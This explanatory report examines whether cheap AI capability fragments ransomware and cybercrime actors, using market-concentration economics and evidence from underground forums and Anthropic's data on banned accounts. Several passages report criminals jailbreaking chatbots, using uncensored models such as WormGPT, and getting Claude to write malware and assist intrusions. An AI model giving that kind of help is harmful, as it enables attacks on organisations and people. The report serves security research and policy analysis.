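# Does cheap AI capability fragment threat actors, and what does fragmentation break?

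## What does it mean for threat actors to fragment, and how is it measured?

A threat actor is a person, group or state that carries out or prepares deliberate harm. Threat actors fragment when the same amount of harm comes from more, and smaller, independent actors than before. The opposite is concentration, in which a few large actors cause most of the harm. The difference matters to police forces and security companies because several of their main tools work best against a short list of adversaries. These tools are attribution (working out who carried out an attack), deterrence (making attackers expect punishment or failure), takedowns (seizing or disabling an attacker's infrastructure) and intelligence-led prevention (gathering information on the most harmful actors to choose whom to investigate and block).

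AI systems can now do technical work that once required a criminal to practice for a long time or hire a specialist. If a shortage of skill kept the number of serious attackers small, AI could multiply them. But it might change little, since criminals have been able to buy skill for years. Most of the evidence comes from cybercrime, above all ransomware, which is malicious software that locks a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment to unlock them.

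### A criminal supply chain

According to *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a small population of skilled people in the 1980s and early 1990s built their own tools and broke into networks themselves. Later hackers sold their tools, but these were hard to use, so a second trade developed in helping customers run them. In time, sellers found it more profitable to rent out the tools and the help together. The result is cybercrime-as-a-service, the sale or rental of criminal tools, access and support to people who do not build their own.

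A ransomware attack can involve half a dozen different actors. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and National Crime Agency described the steps in a 2023 white paper, *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*. An attack often starts with a stealer, malware that copies saved passwords and browser cookies from infected machines. Stealers rent for hundreds to thousands of dollars a month, and the renter may pay someone else to send the emails that spread them. The passwords then go on sale in bulk, mostly for under $100 each.

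Initial access brokers buy stolen logins or scan the internet for unpatched devices. They filter out home computers, check that each login works, look up what the company behind it is worth, and resell the promising ones. The NCSC put the price in the thousands of dollars, but it has since dropped. The news site The Record reports figures from the firm Darkweb IQ showing that the average fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026. So a newcomer who cannot break into a company can already buy access for a few hundred dollars.

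The buyer is typically an affiliate, an attacker who uses a ransomware group's software and brand. The affiliate moves through the victim's network, copies the valuable data and locks the files. The group supplies the locking software, a web portal for customising it, a chat system for negotiating, and a leak site where it names victims and threatens to publish their data. In return it takes a share of the ransom, normally the smaller one. This arrangement is called ransomware-as-a-service. LockBit, for years the biggest such group, advertised a split of 80% to the affiliate and 20% to itself. *Showing the Receipts* (Cable, Gray and McCoy, 2024) traced payments on the Bitcoin blockchain and found that they largely match this split. Finally, money launderers break the ransom into small transactions and pass it through several exchanges, some of them complicit, to turn it into ordinary currency.

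Some attacks involve far fewer people. The group behind Conti kept most of the work in-house and paid its operators salaries plus commission. *IOCTA 2026* (2026), an assessment of internet crime by the EU police agency Europol, describes closed groups such as Cl0p and Play, whose members write their own malware and carry out the attacks themselves. Someone working alone can get ransomware source code cheaply, either by buying it (a seller once listed Dharma's for $2,000) or by downloading the leaked code of LockBit or Conti.

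But the service model is the most common, and under it there may be several correct answers to who carried out an attack. When an affiliate attacked Royal Mail, the British postal service, LockBit at first denied responsibility. It changed its account after working out which of its affiliates was behind the attack.

### People, brands and suppliers

Writers on cybercrime use "fragmentation" for at least three different developments. New attackers may join while the old ones carry on as before, which raises the number of actors. The largest actors may lose share to others, which spreads out the harm. Or the same people may keep working under new names, which adds names but no independent actors.

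Threat actors rename themselves often enough to make a simple count of names unreliable. Cable and colleagues traced where ransom money ended up and calculated, for pairs of payment addresses, what fraction of the funds reached the same destinations. Conti, Ryuk, Black Basta, Karakurt, Royal and Akira overlapped heavily. A count of names would treat these as six groups, but earlier reports had already described several of them as Conti's successors. However, two unrelated groups that shared an affiliate or a launderer would also show overlapping money, so the overlap proves that the names are connected but not how closely.

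Code does not reliably identify a group either. Europol distinguishes a ransomware brand, the name criminals choose for themselves, from a ransomware family, a set of samples with a common codebase. It observed more than 120 active brands in 2025, with overlapping administrators and affiliates. DragonForce, one of those brands, builds its software from the leaked code of both Conti and LockBit, so recognising the code does not tell an analyst who is using it.

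Counting brands can also hide attackers. *Inside LockBit* (2025) describes the database leaked from LockBit in 2025, which logs each affiliate's visits to the platform and lists invitations to a $777 entry-level programme. All of those affiliates appear as one entry in a list of ransomware groups.

Fragmentation can also be measured among suppliers, who can consolidate while attackers fragment. Suppose fifty gangs each write their own phishing kit, a set of fake login pages with software to collect what victims type. A few years later, a thousand people are renting one excellent kit from a single seller. The number of attackers has grown from fifty to a thousand, while the number of kit makers has fallen from fifty to one.

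Real cases look much like this. In October 2025 police arrested seven people who ran a "SIM farm", a bank of 1,200 devices holding 40,000 SIM cards, which they rented out to criminals who needed phone numbers in other people's names. According to Europol, customers had used it to create more than 49 million online accounts for purposes including fraud, extortion and migrant smuggling. Police can also target suppliers like this when there are too many customers to pursue. Anyone making a claim about fragmentation therefore has to specify which level they mean.

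### Three ways to count

The simplest measure of fragmentation is the number of active groups. Analysts usually pair it with the top-10 share, the percentage of all victims that the ten largest groups claim. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2025), a quarterly review from a security company, uses both. The number of groups can grow while a few groups still claim a large share of victims. Black Kite's *Threat Actors Surge*, from a firm that rates companies' cyber risk, counted 61 new ransomware groups, more than one a week, over the period its 2026 figures cover, while the top five still accounted for 43.6% of victims.

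The top-10 share also has a limitation, because it doesn't show how the ten groups divide their portion. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (2026) gives 71 active groups and a top-10 share of 71.1%. That share could come from ten groups with about 7% each, or from one group with 62% and nine with 1% each.

Economists who study monopoly use a measure that avoids the problem, the Herfindahl index. Write each actor's share of the total as a fraction, square it, and add up the squares:

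H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

H is the chance that the same actor carried out two attacks picked at random (allowing the same attack to be picked twice). Its inverse, 1/H, is the effective number of actors, which is the number of equal-sized actors that would give the same H. If the other 61 groups in Check Point's market share the remainder equally, the effective number is about 19 in the even version and below 3 in the lopsided one.

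The effective number also puts a crowd of tiny newcomers in proportion. Take ten groups with 10% of attacks each. H is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, and the effective number is 10. Now 100 newcomers arrive and together take 10% of attacks, or 0.1% apiece, which leaves the old groups with 9% each. The old groups contribute 10 × 0.0081 = 0.081 to the index and the newcomers contribute 100 × 0.000001 = 0.0001. H is 0.0811, and the effective number is about 12.3. The plain count has risen elevenfold and the effective number by less than a quarter. Compare a market in which no newcomers arrive but each of the ten old groups splits into two equal halves:

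| | Ten equal groups | 100 small newcomers join | Each of the ten splits in two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | 10 | 110 | 20 |
| Top-10 share | 100% | 90% | 50% |
| Herfindahl index | 0.1 | 0.0811 | 0.05 |
| Effective number | 10 | 12.3 | 20 |

The newcomers affect the plain count far more than the split does, while the split has the larger effect on the effective number. For a police force that wants to know how much harm it could stop by removing a few groups, the effective number is the better guide. It is a poor guide where a single success by any attacker would be intolerable, because it gives small attackers almost no weight. None of the three measures can detect renaming. If the same people run both halves of every split group, the change in the last column isn't real, and the effective number of crews is still 10.

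Measures of fragmentation can differ widely in practice. *Analyzing Concentration, Temporal Routines and Targeting in Public Ransomware Leak Site Data* (Müller and Yannikos, 2026) covers 27,629 leak-site posts from 325 groups. The top 15 groups made more than half of the posts, and the bottom 190 made fewer than 5%. The published shares imply an effective number of at most about 37. The records span several years, and many of the groups never operated at the same time, so these figures do not describe the market on any given day.

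### What leak sites record

Nearly all such figures come from leak sites, because criminals publish them and anyone can count the entries. But counting them is harder than it sounds. Müller and Yannikos merged two public trackers, which they read on 4 March 2026. One listed 257 groups and the other 298, and the combined list had 325 after they reconciled the spellings. They also removed 498 posts that were announcements with no victim.

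Ransomware groups typically post on their leak sites only the victims who refused to negotiate or broke off talks, so those who paid quickly don't appear, according to *Ransomware Under Pressure* (Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google's threat intelligence staff. Check Point Research puts the share of victims who pay at 25–40%, and argues that large brands have a commercial reason to hand over working decryption keys while short-lived groups do not. If victims know this and pay the large brands more readily, leak sites make the market look more fragmented than it is. For example, one large group might attack 100 companies and be paid by 40, while ten small groups together attack another 100 and are paid by 10. The large group would then account for half of the attacks but only 60 of the 150 posts, or 40%.

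Other gaps have the opposite effect and make the count too low. A leak site takes money and effort to run, and some attackers do without one. These are probably the smallest attackers, so a count of leak sites misses much of the group that cheap AI might enlarge.

In *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks*, Meurs, Junger and colleagues (2025) studied how many ransomware attacks go unseen in the Netherlands. They used capture-recapture, a method devised for counting wild animals, to compare several incomplete lists and infer from the overlap how many cases were on none of them. Their lists came from the police, an incident response firm (which helps victims recover) and leak sites, and covered 2019 to 2022. They estimated about 356 attacks on large and medium companies. The leak sites listed 61 Dutch victims of all sizes, so they showed at most about one in six of those attacks. The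 estimate for small companies ran into the thousands, but its error range was so wide that the researchers call it unreliable. This makes fragmentation harder to measure, because small attackers seem likely to target small companies.

Some posts are false. Sadayappan and colleagues saw numerous cases of groups inventing victims, exaggerating, or reposting old claims, including one group that called itself Babuk 2.0. New groups have a strong incentive to appear active, so false posts probably inflate the number of groups more than they distort the totals of established ones, though nobody seems to have measured this.

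The definition of fragmentation refers to harm, but a count of leak-site posts gives each post the same weight, whatever the damage. FunkSec had the busiest leak site between December 2024 and January 2025, yet many of its incidents were low-impact website break-ins. In the payments that Cable and colleagues collected, the average ransom was $905,000 and the median $254,000, so a minority of very large payments made up much of the money. Victims' losses also vary widely. Computer Weekly, reporting on Meurs's research, gives an average loss of €514,000, and €2.1 million where the attackers also stole data. If the biggest groups also hit the biggest victims, measuring by money would show more concentration than counting posts.

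Incident response firms offer a partial check because they see both victims who paid and victims who refused. One such firm, S-RM, dealt with 67 ransomware groups in 2025, up from 58 the year before, according to DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026). These firms' clients tend to be companies that can afford them, so their data also include few small victims.

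### Two claims to test

These measures make it possible to test the claim that, as AI makes criminal skill easier to obtain, the effective number of independent attackers, weighted by the harm they do, rises above what it would otherwise have been. A longer list of brands would establish this only if the new names belonged to new people, those people did a real share of the harm, and AI had made the difference, rather than takedowns, quarrels or leaked code. Hughes and colleagues describe two possible outcomes that would look quite different in the data. In one, a "cybercrime-gang-in-a-box" lets a single person automate what now takes a chain of hired services. In the other, chatbots make it easier to start in cybercrime but leave its economic structure unchanged.

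The second claim, about what fragmentation breaks, is that *for the same total harm, a given effort at attribution, deterrence, takedown or intelligence-led prevention stops less of that harm when the effective number of attackers is higher.* This could be true of some defences and not others. It could also be true when defenders target attackers but not when they target suppliers. For example, if a thousand attackers all rent their phishing kit from one seller, arresting that seller could disrupt all of them.

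## Why might cheaper capability create many small actors, or strengthen a few large ones?

Many people expect cheap AI to produce many new attackers. *Acting in Self-Defense*, an opinion piece by Williams in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, puts the start-up costs of a cybercriminal business at "often under $500", but gives no source for the figure. It also argues that beginners no longer need the technical knowledge to adapt published attack code.

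Economists have long asked a similar question about why some industries have hundreds of small firms and others have a handful of big ones. Their models support the common view under some conditions and the opposite view under others.

### When starting gets cheaper

Suppose people decide whether to become attackers by comparing what they would earn with what it costs to get started. Polo (2019), in *Entry games and free entry equilibria*, sets out the standard model. Everyone who enters sells into the same market, and the price P falls as the total quantity Q rises:

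P = A − bQ

A is the price when almost nothing is on sale, and b is how fast the price drops as more goes on sale. Each unit costs c to produce, and starting up costs F, which for a criminal would include training, tools and contacts. In a drug market, P is the street price. In ransomware, P is better understood as the average takings from an attack, which could fall as attackers use up the richest and least protected victims.

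If n identical attackers each choose the quantity that earns them the most, given what the others do, each one produces (A − c)/(b(n + 1)) and earns (A − c)²/(b(n + 1)²) before paying the entry cost. These earnings shrink as n grows. Newcomers therefore keep arriving until the earnings only just cover F, which happens when

n = (A − c)/√(bF) − 1

If A − c = 100 and b = 1, an entry cost of 100 supports 100/10 − 1 = 9 attackers. Lowering the entry cost to 25 raises the number to 100/5 − 1 = 19. Each attacker then produces 5 units instead of 10, so total crime rises only from 90 to 95. This is close to pure fragmentation, with about twice as many attackers committing about the same amount of crime.

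A fall in running costs adds attackers without changing their size. Substituting the formula for n into each attacker's output gives √(F/b), which doesn't depend on c. If AI lowers c by 10 while F stays at 100, the market holds ten attackers instead of nine, each as big as before. So AI makes attackers smaller only if it lowers the cost of starting. It probably lowers both costs, since starting costs include learning to program and running costs include writing each phishing email.

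The small rise in total crime depends on attackers competing for the same victims, and in ransomware they may hardly compete. *Beyond the Hype*, a 2026 commentary by Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the supply of potential victims as effectively unlimited, because so many organisations have weak security. If that's right, a newcomer takes few victims from other attackers. Cheaper entry would then add new crime more than it split existing crime among more attackers, and the number of attackers would depend mostly on how many people were willing to try.

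### Doing without a gang

The entry model doesn't explain why some attackers are individuals while others, such as Conti, have payrolls. Lusthaus (2025) argues that many groupings of cybercriminals could count as firms. Its examples include DarkSide, which attacked the fuel company Colonial Pipeline in 2021, and REvil, which attacked the software company Kaseya the same year.

*The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937) gives the classic explanation of why firms exist. Economists of the time held that prices coordinate production without anyone in charge, which didn't explain why people work for employers. Coase argued that using a market is costly. A buyer has to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each job, and often can't specify the job exactly in advance. An employer replaces all those contracts with one, under which the worker agrees to follow directions within certain limits. But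 managing people is costly too, and the cost rises as the firm grows. A firm therefore expands until doing one more task itself costs as much as buying it from outside.

Both options carry extra risks for criminals. They can't sue a supplier who cheats them, and anyone they work with may inform on them. Suppose an extortionist needs a coder, a translator and a negotiator. If an AI model can do all three jobs, the extortionist doesn't need to hire or manage anyone, and one person can run an attack that used to take a gang.

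Replacing gang members with AI would not by itself cause fragmentation. If a gang of ten shrinks to one person and the other nine give up crime, there is still one actor, causing as much harm as before. Fragmentation requires some of the nine to set up on their own. The AI that replaced them would make this easier, since each could use it to do the work of the other gang members.

Under Coase's theory, AI could also make groups larger, if it reduces the cost of organising people more than the cost of using markets. In a footnote, Coase observed that most inventions change both costs, so an invention can make firms larger or smaller. The telephone, for example, would make firms smaller if it reduced the cost of using markets more. AI could help the head of a ransomware group check affiliates' work, answer their questions and keep the accounts, so the group could take on more people than one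 person can now supervise.

### When AI helps the strongest most

The calculation in which the market grew from nine attackers to nineteen assumed that all attackers were alike. Polo also covers markets with a few strong firms and a fringe of small, identical ones. The small firms enter or leave until they just break even. When costs fall only for the strong firms, they expand and the fringe shrinks by the same amount, so total output doesn't change.

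Criminals could see a similar pattern if AI is most useful to those who know what to ask for and can tell when the answer is wrong. Hughes and colleagues studied criminal forums and found that the benefits had so far gone largely to people who already had skills.

The table below uses the same numbers as before, except that one of the nine original attackers becomes a leader whose running costs drop by 20 per unit.

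| | Starting point | Entry cost falls to 25 | Leader's running costs fall | Both happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 9 | 19 | 7 | 15 |
| Leader's output | 10 | 5 | 30 | 25 |
| Output of each other attacker | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Total output | 90 | 95 | 90 | 95 |
| Leader's share | 11% | 5% | 33% | 26% |
| Effective number | 9 | 19 | 5.4 | 9.3 |

When only the leader benefits, two small attackers drop out and the leader's share triples. The last column is probably the most realistic, because both beginners and experts can buy AI. In that column, the number of attackers rises by two thirds while the effective number barely changes. The market therefore appears to have fragmented by a count of attackers, but to have concentrated by the leader's share.

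### A race to be trusted

Making skill easier to acquire might also strengthen large groups, because they compete on reputation as well as skill. Victims have more reason to pay a group known for handing over working keys, and RUSI counts distinct brands, which build notoriety and trust in negotiations, among the causes of ransomware's growth. Affiliates also need to trust the group to pay them their share. A newcomer can use AI to match an established group's software and still have no track record to show victims or affiliates.

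Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* explains how competition of this kind can keep an industry concentrated however large it grows. Some of the costs a firm can't recover are outside its control, such as the price of the smallest workable factory. If these are the only ones, a bigger market has room for more firms, and each firm's share can shrink towards nothing. But firms also choose to spend money on advertising or research to beat their rivals, which economists call endogenous sunk costs. As the market grows, leading it is worth more, so every serious competitor spends more, and the rising cost of competing keeps newcomers out.

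Polo illustrates this with a simple model of advertising. It can be adapted to ransomware groups that compete for affiliates by spending on reputation and service. Say that all the groups together earn R, before paying for entry or reputation, and that group i spends xᵢ on its reputation. Its share of the market is

xᵢ^γ / (x₁^γ + x₂^γ + … + xₙ^γ)

where γ measures how strongly affiliates respond to the spending. If γ is 0 they ignore it and every group gets an equal share. When all the groups spend the amount that is best for them, each spends γR(n − 1)/n². Groups enter until an equal share of the earnings only just covers both costs:

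R/n = γR(n − 1)/n² + F

Suppose the entry cost F is one eighteenth of R. The market then has room for 18 groups if affiliates ignore reputation, but only three if they respond to it with a strength γ of 1.25. If AI reduces the entry cost to zero, the number of groups has no upper limit when affiliates ignore reputation, but when γ is 1.25 it rises only to a ceiling of five. This ceiling is γ/(γ − 1) whenever γ is greater than 1. When γ is 1 or less, affiliates respond too weakly to create a ceiling, and cheap entry fragments the market.

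*Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?* (Robinson and Chiang, 1996) compared lawful industries with the two sorts of cost and found that the data supported most of the theory's predictions. Where firms did not compete through advertising and research, minimum concentration was lower and fell faster as markets grew.

The theory may fit criminal groups less well. A soft drinks company can spend decades building a brand that the law protects, while a ransomware brand can lose its value in a day if police seize its servers. Building a reputation also takes money, which criminals can't raise from investors. The theory applies more naturally to ransomware platforms, which recruit affiliates, than to the affiliates themselves. It's quite possible that the race to spend on reputation limits the number of platforms to a handful while cheap entry multiplies the affiliates.

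### Is skill what holds criminals back?

The arguments for fragmentation assume that more people would commit serious cybercrime if they had the skill. Part of the argument for concentration relies on a similar assumption, since AI can multiply an expert's output only if technical work is what limits it. *Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) offers a way to check these assumptions. It treats cybercriminals as entrepreneurs and examines what a new type of crime needs to get started, what keeps people out, how the crime can grow, what slows that growth, why defenders fail to stop it, and what finally limits its size.

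AI could lower a barrier to entry, letting in people who could not start before and raising the number of attackers. Or it could relieve a bottleneck, so that existing attackers can do more and grow bigger. It could also do neither where a crime is saturated, because criminals there are already competing for the same limited resources and better tools mostly help them take business from each other.

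Lack of skill may keep some people out of cybercrime, but criminals can already rent tools and buy access to networks, and some sellers cater to beginners. *Junk gun ransomware*, from the security company Sophos, describes crude ransomware found on forums for less skilled criminals. Sophos compares it to cheap, unreliable handguns, which lower the cost of getting started and don't require good criminal connections. If products like these already let in most of the people who wanted to try, AI will add fewer new criminals.

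The bottleneck is often "boring" logistical work rather than hacking. Hughes and colleagues single out administration, managing customers and turning the proceeds into usable money. Suppose a crew can break into 40 companies a month but can handle only five negotiations. An AI tool that doubles its break-ins to 80 will earn it nothing extra, whereas one that negotiates could multiply its income by eight. Funding is another constraint. Anderson and colleagues point out on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper that a malware gang can't raise venture capital for a new idea or sell shares to the public, so it has to fund new products from its profits. This probably favours groups that are already making money.

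RUSI argues more broadly that new business models have driven cybercrime more than new technology has. When ransomware took off in the late 2010s, much of its software resembled banking malware that had been around for nearly a decade, but criminals had changed how they worked. They switched from targeting individuals to targeting organisations, which could pay more, and they ran each attack by hand and tailored the ransom to the victim. They also specialised and began to take payment in cryptocurrency. RUSI adds that criminals tend to innovate when their income is under threat, and otherwise stick with what works.

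On this view, ransomware groups are limited by how many victims they can manage, not by access to victims. The group Cl0p once used a single flaw in the MOVEit file-transfer software to take data relating to more than a thousand victims. RUSI notes signs that the group then struggled to manage so many at once. AI that finds more flaws would have made that problem worse.

Cryptocurrency is itself a technology, and it mattered because it gave criminals a cheap and reliable way to collect ransoms on a large scale, so this history doesn't quite show that technology is unimportant. The better lesson may be that a technology changes cybercrime when it eases whatever is limiting criminals at the time. RUSI's point about sticking with what works applies best to established groups. A beginner without a working method may have more reason to experiment.

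According to RUSI, ransomware groups copy entire databases and then lack the time, knowledge or English to find the damaging material in them. AI might relieve this bottleneck. One group, FulcrumSec, has used a language model to search stolen data for leverage during a negotiation. In March 2026 a criminal marketplace called Leak Bazaar opened to make money from data stolen in ransomware attacks. RUSI found limited evidence that such uses are widespread. If they spread, established groups should gain first because they hold large stores of stolen files. Small attackers would catch up only if someone sold the analysis as a service, which RUSI thinks could happen.

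### Would a monopoly commit less crime?

Whether fragmentation is bad, apart from the trouble it causes the police, is an older question. Buchanan (1972), in *Defense of Organized Crime*, argued that some monopoly in crime has advantages for society. A monopolist produces less than competing firms would, to keep the price up. This harms customers who want a product like bread, but society is better off with less crime. Buchanan also argued that the police can watch and control a few groups more cheaply than many.

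In the entry model, a single attacker facing the original costs would produce 50 units. Two attackers would produce about 67 in total, nine would produce 90, and nineteen would produce 95, so most of the increase comes with the first few competitors. Buchanan's argument therefore gives much more reason to worry about breaking up a monopoly than about a market growing from nine groups to nineteen. Ransomware has dozens of active groups, so it is probably well past the point where a monopolist's restraint would matter.

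Backhaus, in *Defending organized crime?*, objected that a syndicate may also have lower costs, which would tend to increase crime. Criminals need some way to enforce their agreements without courts, and a large organisation can provide this more cheaply than a small one. In the example, however, the monopolist's cost per unit would have to fall by 80 for it to produce as much as nine competitors do, when the gap between the highest price and the original cost is only 100. The objection is stronger against a syndicate that makes crime cheaper for other people, as a ransomware platform does for its affiliates. The platform takes a cut of every ransom, so its operators have good reason to want more attacks.

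Buchanan's argument works best for illegal goods and services, where customers buy less when prices rise. *Police Corruption and Criminal Monopoly* (Sisk, 1982) re-examined it for these "victimless" crimes, taking into account that corrupt police often supply what the criminals need. Extortion, however, has no willing customers. *Welfare effects of forming a criminal organization* (Yahagi, 2018) modelled extortion and found that a central organisation can leave society better or worse off, depending partly on how fiercely the criminals would otherwise compete and partly on how well the boss can identify more valuable victims. A ransomware monopolist might carry out fewer attacks but target hospitals and large companies.

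### Counts, shares and harm per attacker

The various accounts lead to different predictions about what should happen as AI gets cheaper.

| If this is the main effect | Number of attackers | Share of the largest | Harm per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting gets cheaper | Rises | Falls | Falls, unless victims are plentiful |
| One person can replace a gang | Rises if former members go solo | Falls if they do | Rises per person involved |
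| AI helps the strongest most | Falls | Rises | Rises at the top |
| Platforms compete on reputation | Few platforms, perhaps many affiliates | Stays high among platforms | Rises per platform as the market grows |
| Skill was never the constraint | Hardly changes | Hardly changes | Rises only if AI relieves another bottleneck |

A rising number of attackers is consistent with several of these accounts, so it can't show which is right. The largest groups' share is more informative, if the figures count platforms and affiliates separately. Average harm per attacker is also useful, but it can mislead. In the example where entry gets cheaper and the leader gets stronger, average output per attacker falls from 10 to about 6, even though the leader's output rises from 10 to 25.

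## Has AI let unskilled people carry out serious cybercrime?

Cheap AI could fragment cybercrime by bringing in people who could not have attacked anyone before. Here, an unskilled person is roughly someone who could not write working attack software or find their way around a company's network without AI. A serious cybercrime is roughly one that takes money or private data from a large organisation or from many people, or stops an organisation from working.

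So far, AI seems to have mostly helped people who already had some skill. Few well-documented serious attacks, if any, came from someone who was clearly a beginner. But the sources of evidence conflict on how much beginners have gained. These sources are criminals' conversations, an AI company's records of banned users, and investigations of individual attacks. Much of this evidence also predates the AI agents of mid-2026, which can carry out a long series of steps on their own.

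### What criminals tell each other

Hughes and colleagues used CrimeBB, a Cambridge University archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They searched it for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt", and kept every thread that contained one in full. They dropped threads that began before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. That left 97,895 threads, the last of them from December 2025.

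They chose about 3,200 of these to read closely. They drew 300 at random, spread across dates and forums, and another 300 from across the 122 topics that software had sorted the collection into. A language model picked the other 2,600 or so by looking for discussions of "vibe coding", which means describing a program in plain language and letting AI write it. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

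About a fifth of the model's picks had nothing to do with AI, and the rest made vibe coding look common among criminals, although the random sample showed that other uses of AI were far more common. News stories and company reports that collect striking examples of AI-assisted hacking could mislead readers in the same way.

Hughes and colleagues compared what they read with their two scenarios. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", named after a Japanese animated series, one person can use AI to do the work of a gang. In the milder scenario, "Vibercrime", AI makes it easier to get into cybercrime but otherwise changes it little. Skilled criminals would become somewhat more productive, and beginners would probably produce a glut of bad, insecure software that they didn't understand.

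Even in the milder scenario, AI brings in more beginners, but there was little sign of this on the forums. In 2023 and 2024, sellers advertised chatbots such as WormGPT as AI for criminals, with the safety restrictions removed. Forum members begged for free access and speculated at length about the future of hacking. But the researchers found no significant evidence of novices using these products to learn or to build a working tool. People who claimed to have developed one of these products later conceded that anyone could get the same results by tricking ordinary ChatGPT.

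Mainstream chatbots did help people who could already program. These users looked up errors and wrote routine code with AI, much as they had done with search engines and question-and-answer sites. Beginners struggled because they couldn't tell which part of the code was wrong or explain to the model what needed fixing. They also had less reason to try, since the forums were full of ready-made scripts. When one member posted instructions for using the Chinese model DeepSeek to disguise malware, another joked that if this was the next generation of malware, security analysts could do their jobs in an hour a day.

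The AI companies' restrictions also got in the way. From late 2024, members complained that jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to ignore its restrictions) stopped working within days. Some turned to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer seeing how they use them, but found these slower and less capable. Many newcomers also came to the forums to belong to a community of hackers as well as to learn from it, and they disliked the idea of talking to a chatbot instead.

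Criminals adopted AI mainly for schemes that were already automated and needed little skill. They used it to fill spam websites with text and collect advertising money, run fake social media accounts, and keep up romance scams. Many of these schemes bring in only a few hundred dollars a week, and they pay less as more people join. AI may well have added many petty fraudsters but few serious attackers.

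The researchers later extended the collection to 10 July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads, and read 575 of them closely for signs of change. From January 2026, forum members took up Anthropic's model Claude in large numbers, at about the same time as lawful programmers. They used it overwhelmingly for the ordinary programming that any online business needs, and beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. Other members announced projects they had finished with AI's help, then complained that they couldn't make money from them. This fits the view that coding was never these people's main obstacle. Some fraudsters profited more easily from the boom by selling access to Claude that they did not have.

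Beginners may still have succeeded elsewhere. Closed groups don't post on open forums, and someone with a profitable method may prefer to keep it quiet. A beginner who got all the help they needed from a chatbot might never join a forum. Hughes and colleagues answer that useful criminal techniques normally give rise to a trade in tools and tutorials, which they did not see for AI-driven hacking. That is a good reason to doubt that hacking has changed broadly, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a few people working alone have become dangerous.

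### Where fraudsters mention AI

Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, studied fraud on Dread, a large forum reachable only through the anonymity network Tor. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine communities, dating from February 2018 to January 2026. They sorted the communities into six stages of a fraud: hacking tools, stolen data, techniques, forged identities, the fraud itself and the laundering of the proceeds. Then they searched for 32 AI-related terms.

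Only 0.30% of the posts and comments mentioned AI, and 62% of those mentions came from a single hacking community. Even there, only about 1% of posts and comments mentioned it. AI came up three times in the community about defrauding banks and five times in the one about laundering. If these two had discussed AI as often as the hackers did, the counts would have been about 67 and 117.

These figures measure discussion of AI, and people can use it without discussing it. Someone who asks a chatbot to write a letter to a bank has no need to mention it on Dread. Sundriyal and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether the fraudsters had little use for AI, had not yet started using it, or used it without saying so.

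The forum is also a poor place to watch beginners develop. About 91% of its users took part in only one or two of the six stages. The typical member of this group wrote two posts or comments and was active for less than a day. If AI later turned some of them into capable criminals, their posts would not show it. Although the study came out in November 2026, its data end when Hughes and colleagues saw AI coding take off.

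### What banned users asked Claude to do

An AI company can see what people ask its models to do. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, examined 832 accounts that Anthropic, their employer, banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned other accounts in that period, but the study covers only those with enough detail to match the user's activity to ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques.

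Guru and colleagues gave every account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Security analysts usually multiply the components of a risk, so the total is zero if any component is zero. Guru and colleagues added the components instead. A user who had Claude write working malware but never attacked anyone would score zero under multiplication, but still gets points for intent and for the model's help under addition. Adding makes sense for a company deciding which users to worry about, but it also means that a high score is not evidence of a successful attack.

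The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues describe more low- and mid-skilled users asking for help with live operations inside networks, as well as with preparing attacks. Requests related to finding accounts on a compromised network rose by 8.9% and those related to automated data theft by 6.2%, while those related to phishing fell by 8.6%.

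The analysts acknowledge that better detection could explain part of the jump. Suppose Anthropic documents 100 riskier users and 200 less risky ones in the first half of the year. In the second half, it gets better at spotting serious misuse and documents 250 riskier users and again 200 less risky ones. The riskier share would rise from a third to 56% even if no users had changed their behaviour. The shifts in what users asked for were also fairly small, and the median account used Claude for 16 techniques in both halves. The average score was 46.8, so many accounts may have been close to the boundary between low and medium risk, where a small change could have moved many of them across.

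Guru and colleagues removed technical skill from the risk score, to avoid comparing it with itself, and found that it correlated with the rest of the score at only 0.28. Differences in skill therefore account for roughly 8% (0.28 squared) of the variation in the remaining score, which is the most direct evidence here about beginners. Anthropic's shorter summary, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), reports that the least skilled users applied AI to about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled to about 20. Anthropic takes this as a sign that AI can now do highly technical work for people who lack the knowledge to do it themselves.

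That reading is uncertain for three reasons. Part of the remaining score reflects how much the model contributed, so a beginner who relies on Claude for everything could score higher on that part than an expert who needs little help. This would weaken the correlation even if the expert were far more dangerous. It's also hard to judge someone's skill when they work through an AI model, and errors in measuring skill push a correlation towards zero. Finally, every user in the sample had done enough to get banned and leave a detailed record, so the sample probably excludes many people who were too unskilled to get that far.

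A user who asked for help with 16 techniques may not have carried them out. Most users were asking for help with preparation, which may or may not have led to an attack. Two thirds of the accounts used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 of the 832 used it for lateral movement, which means getting from one machine to others inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, almost ten points above the overall mean.

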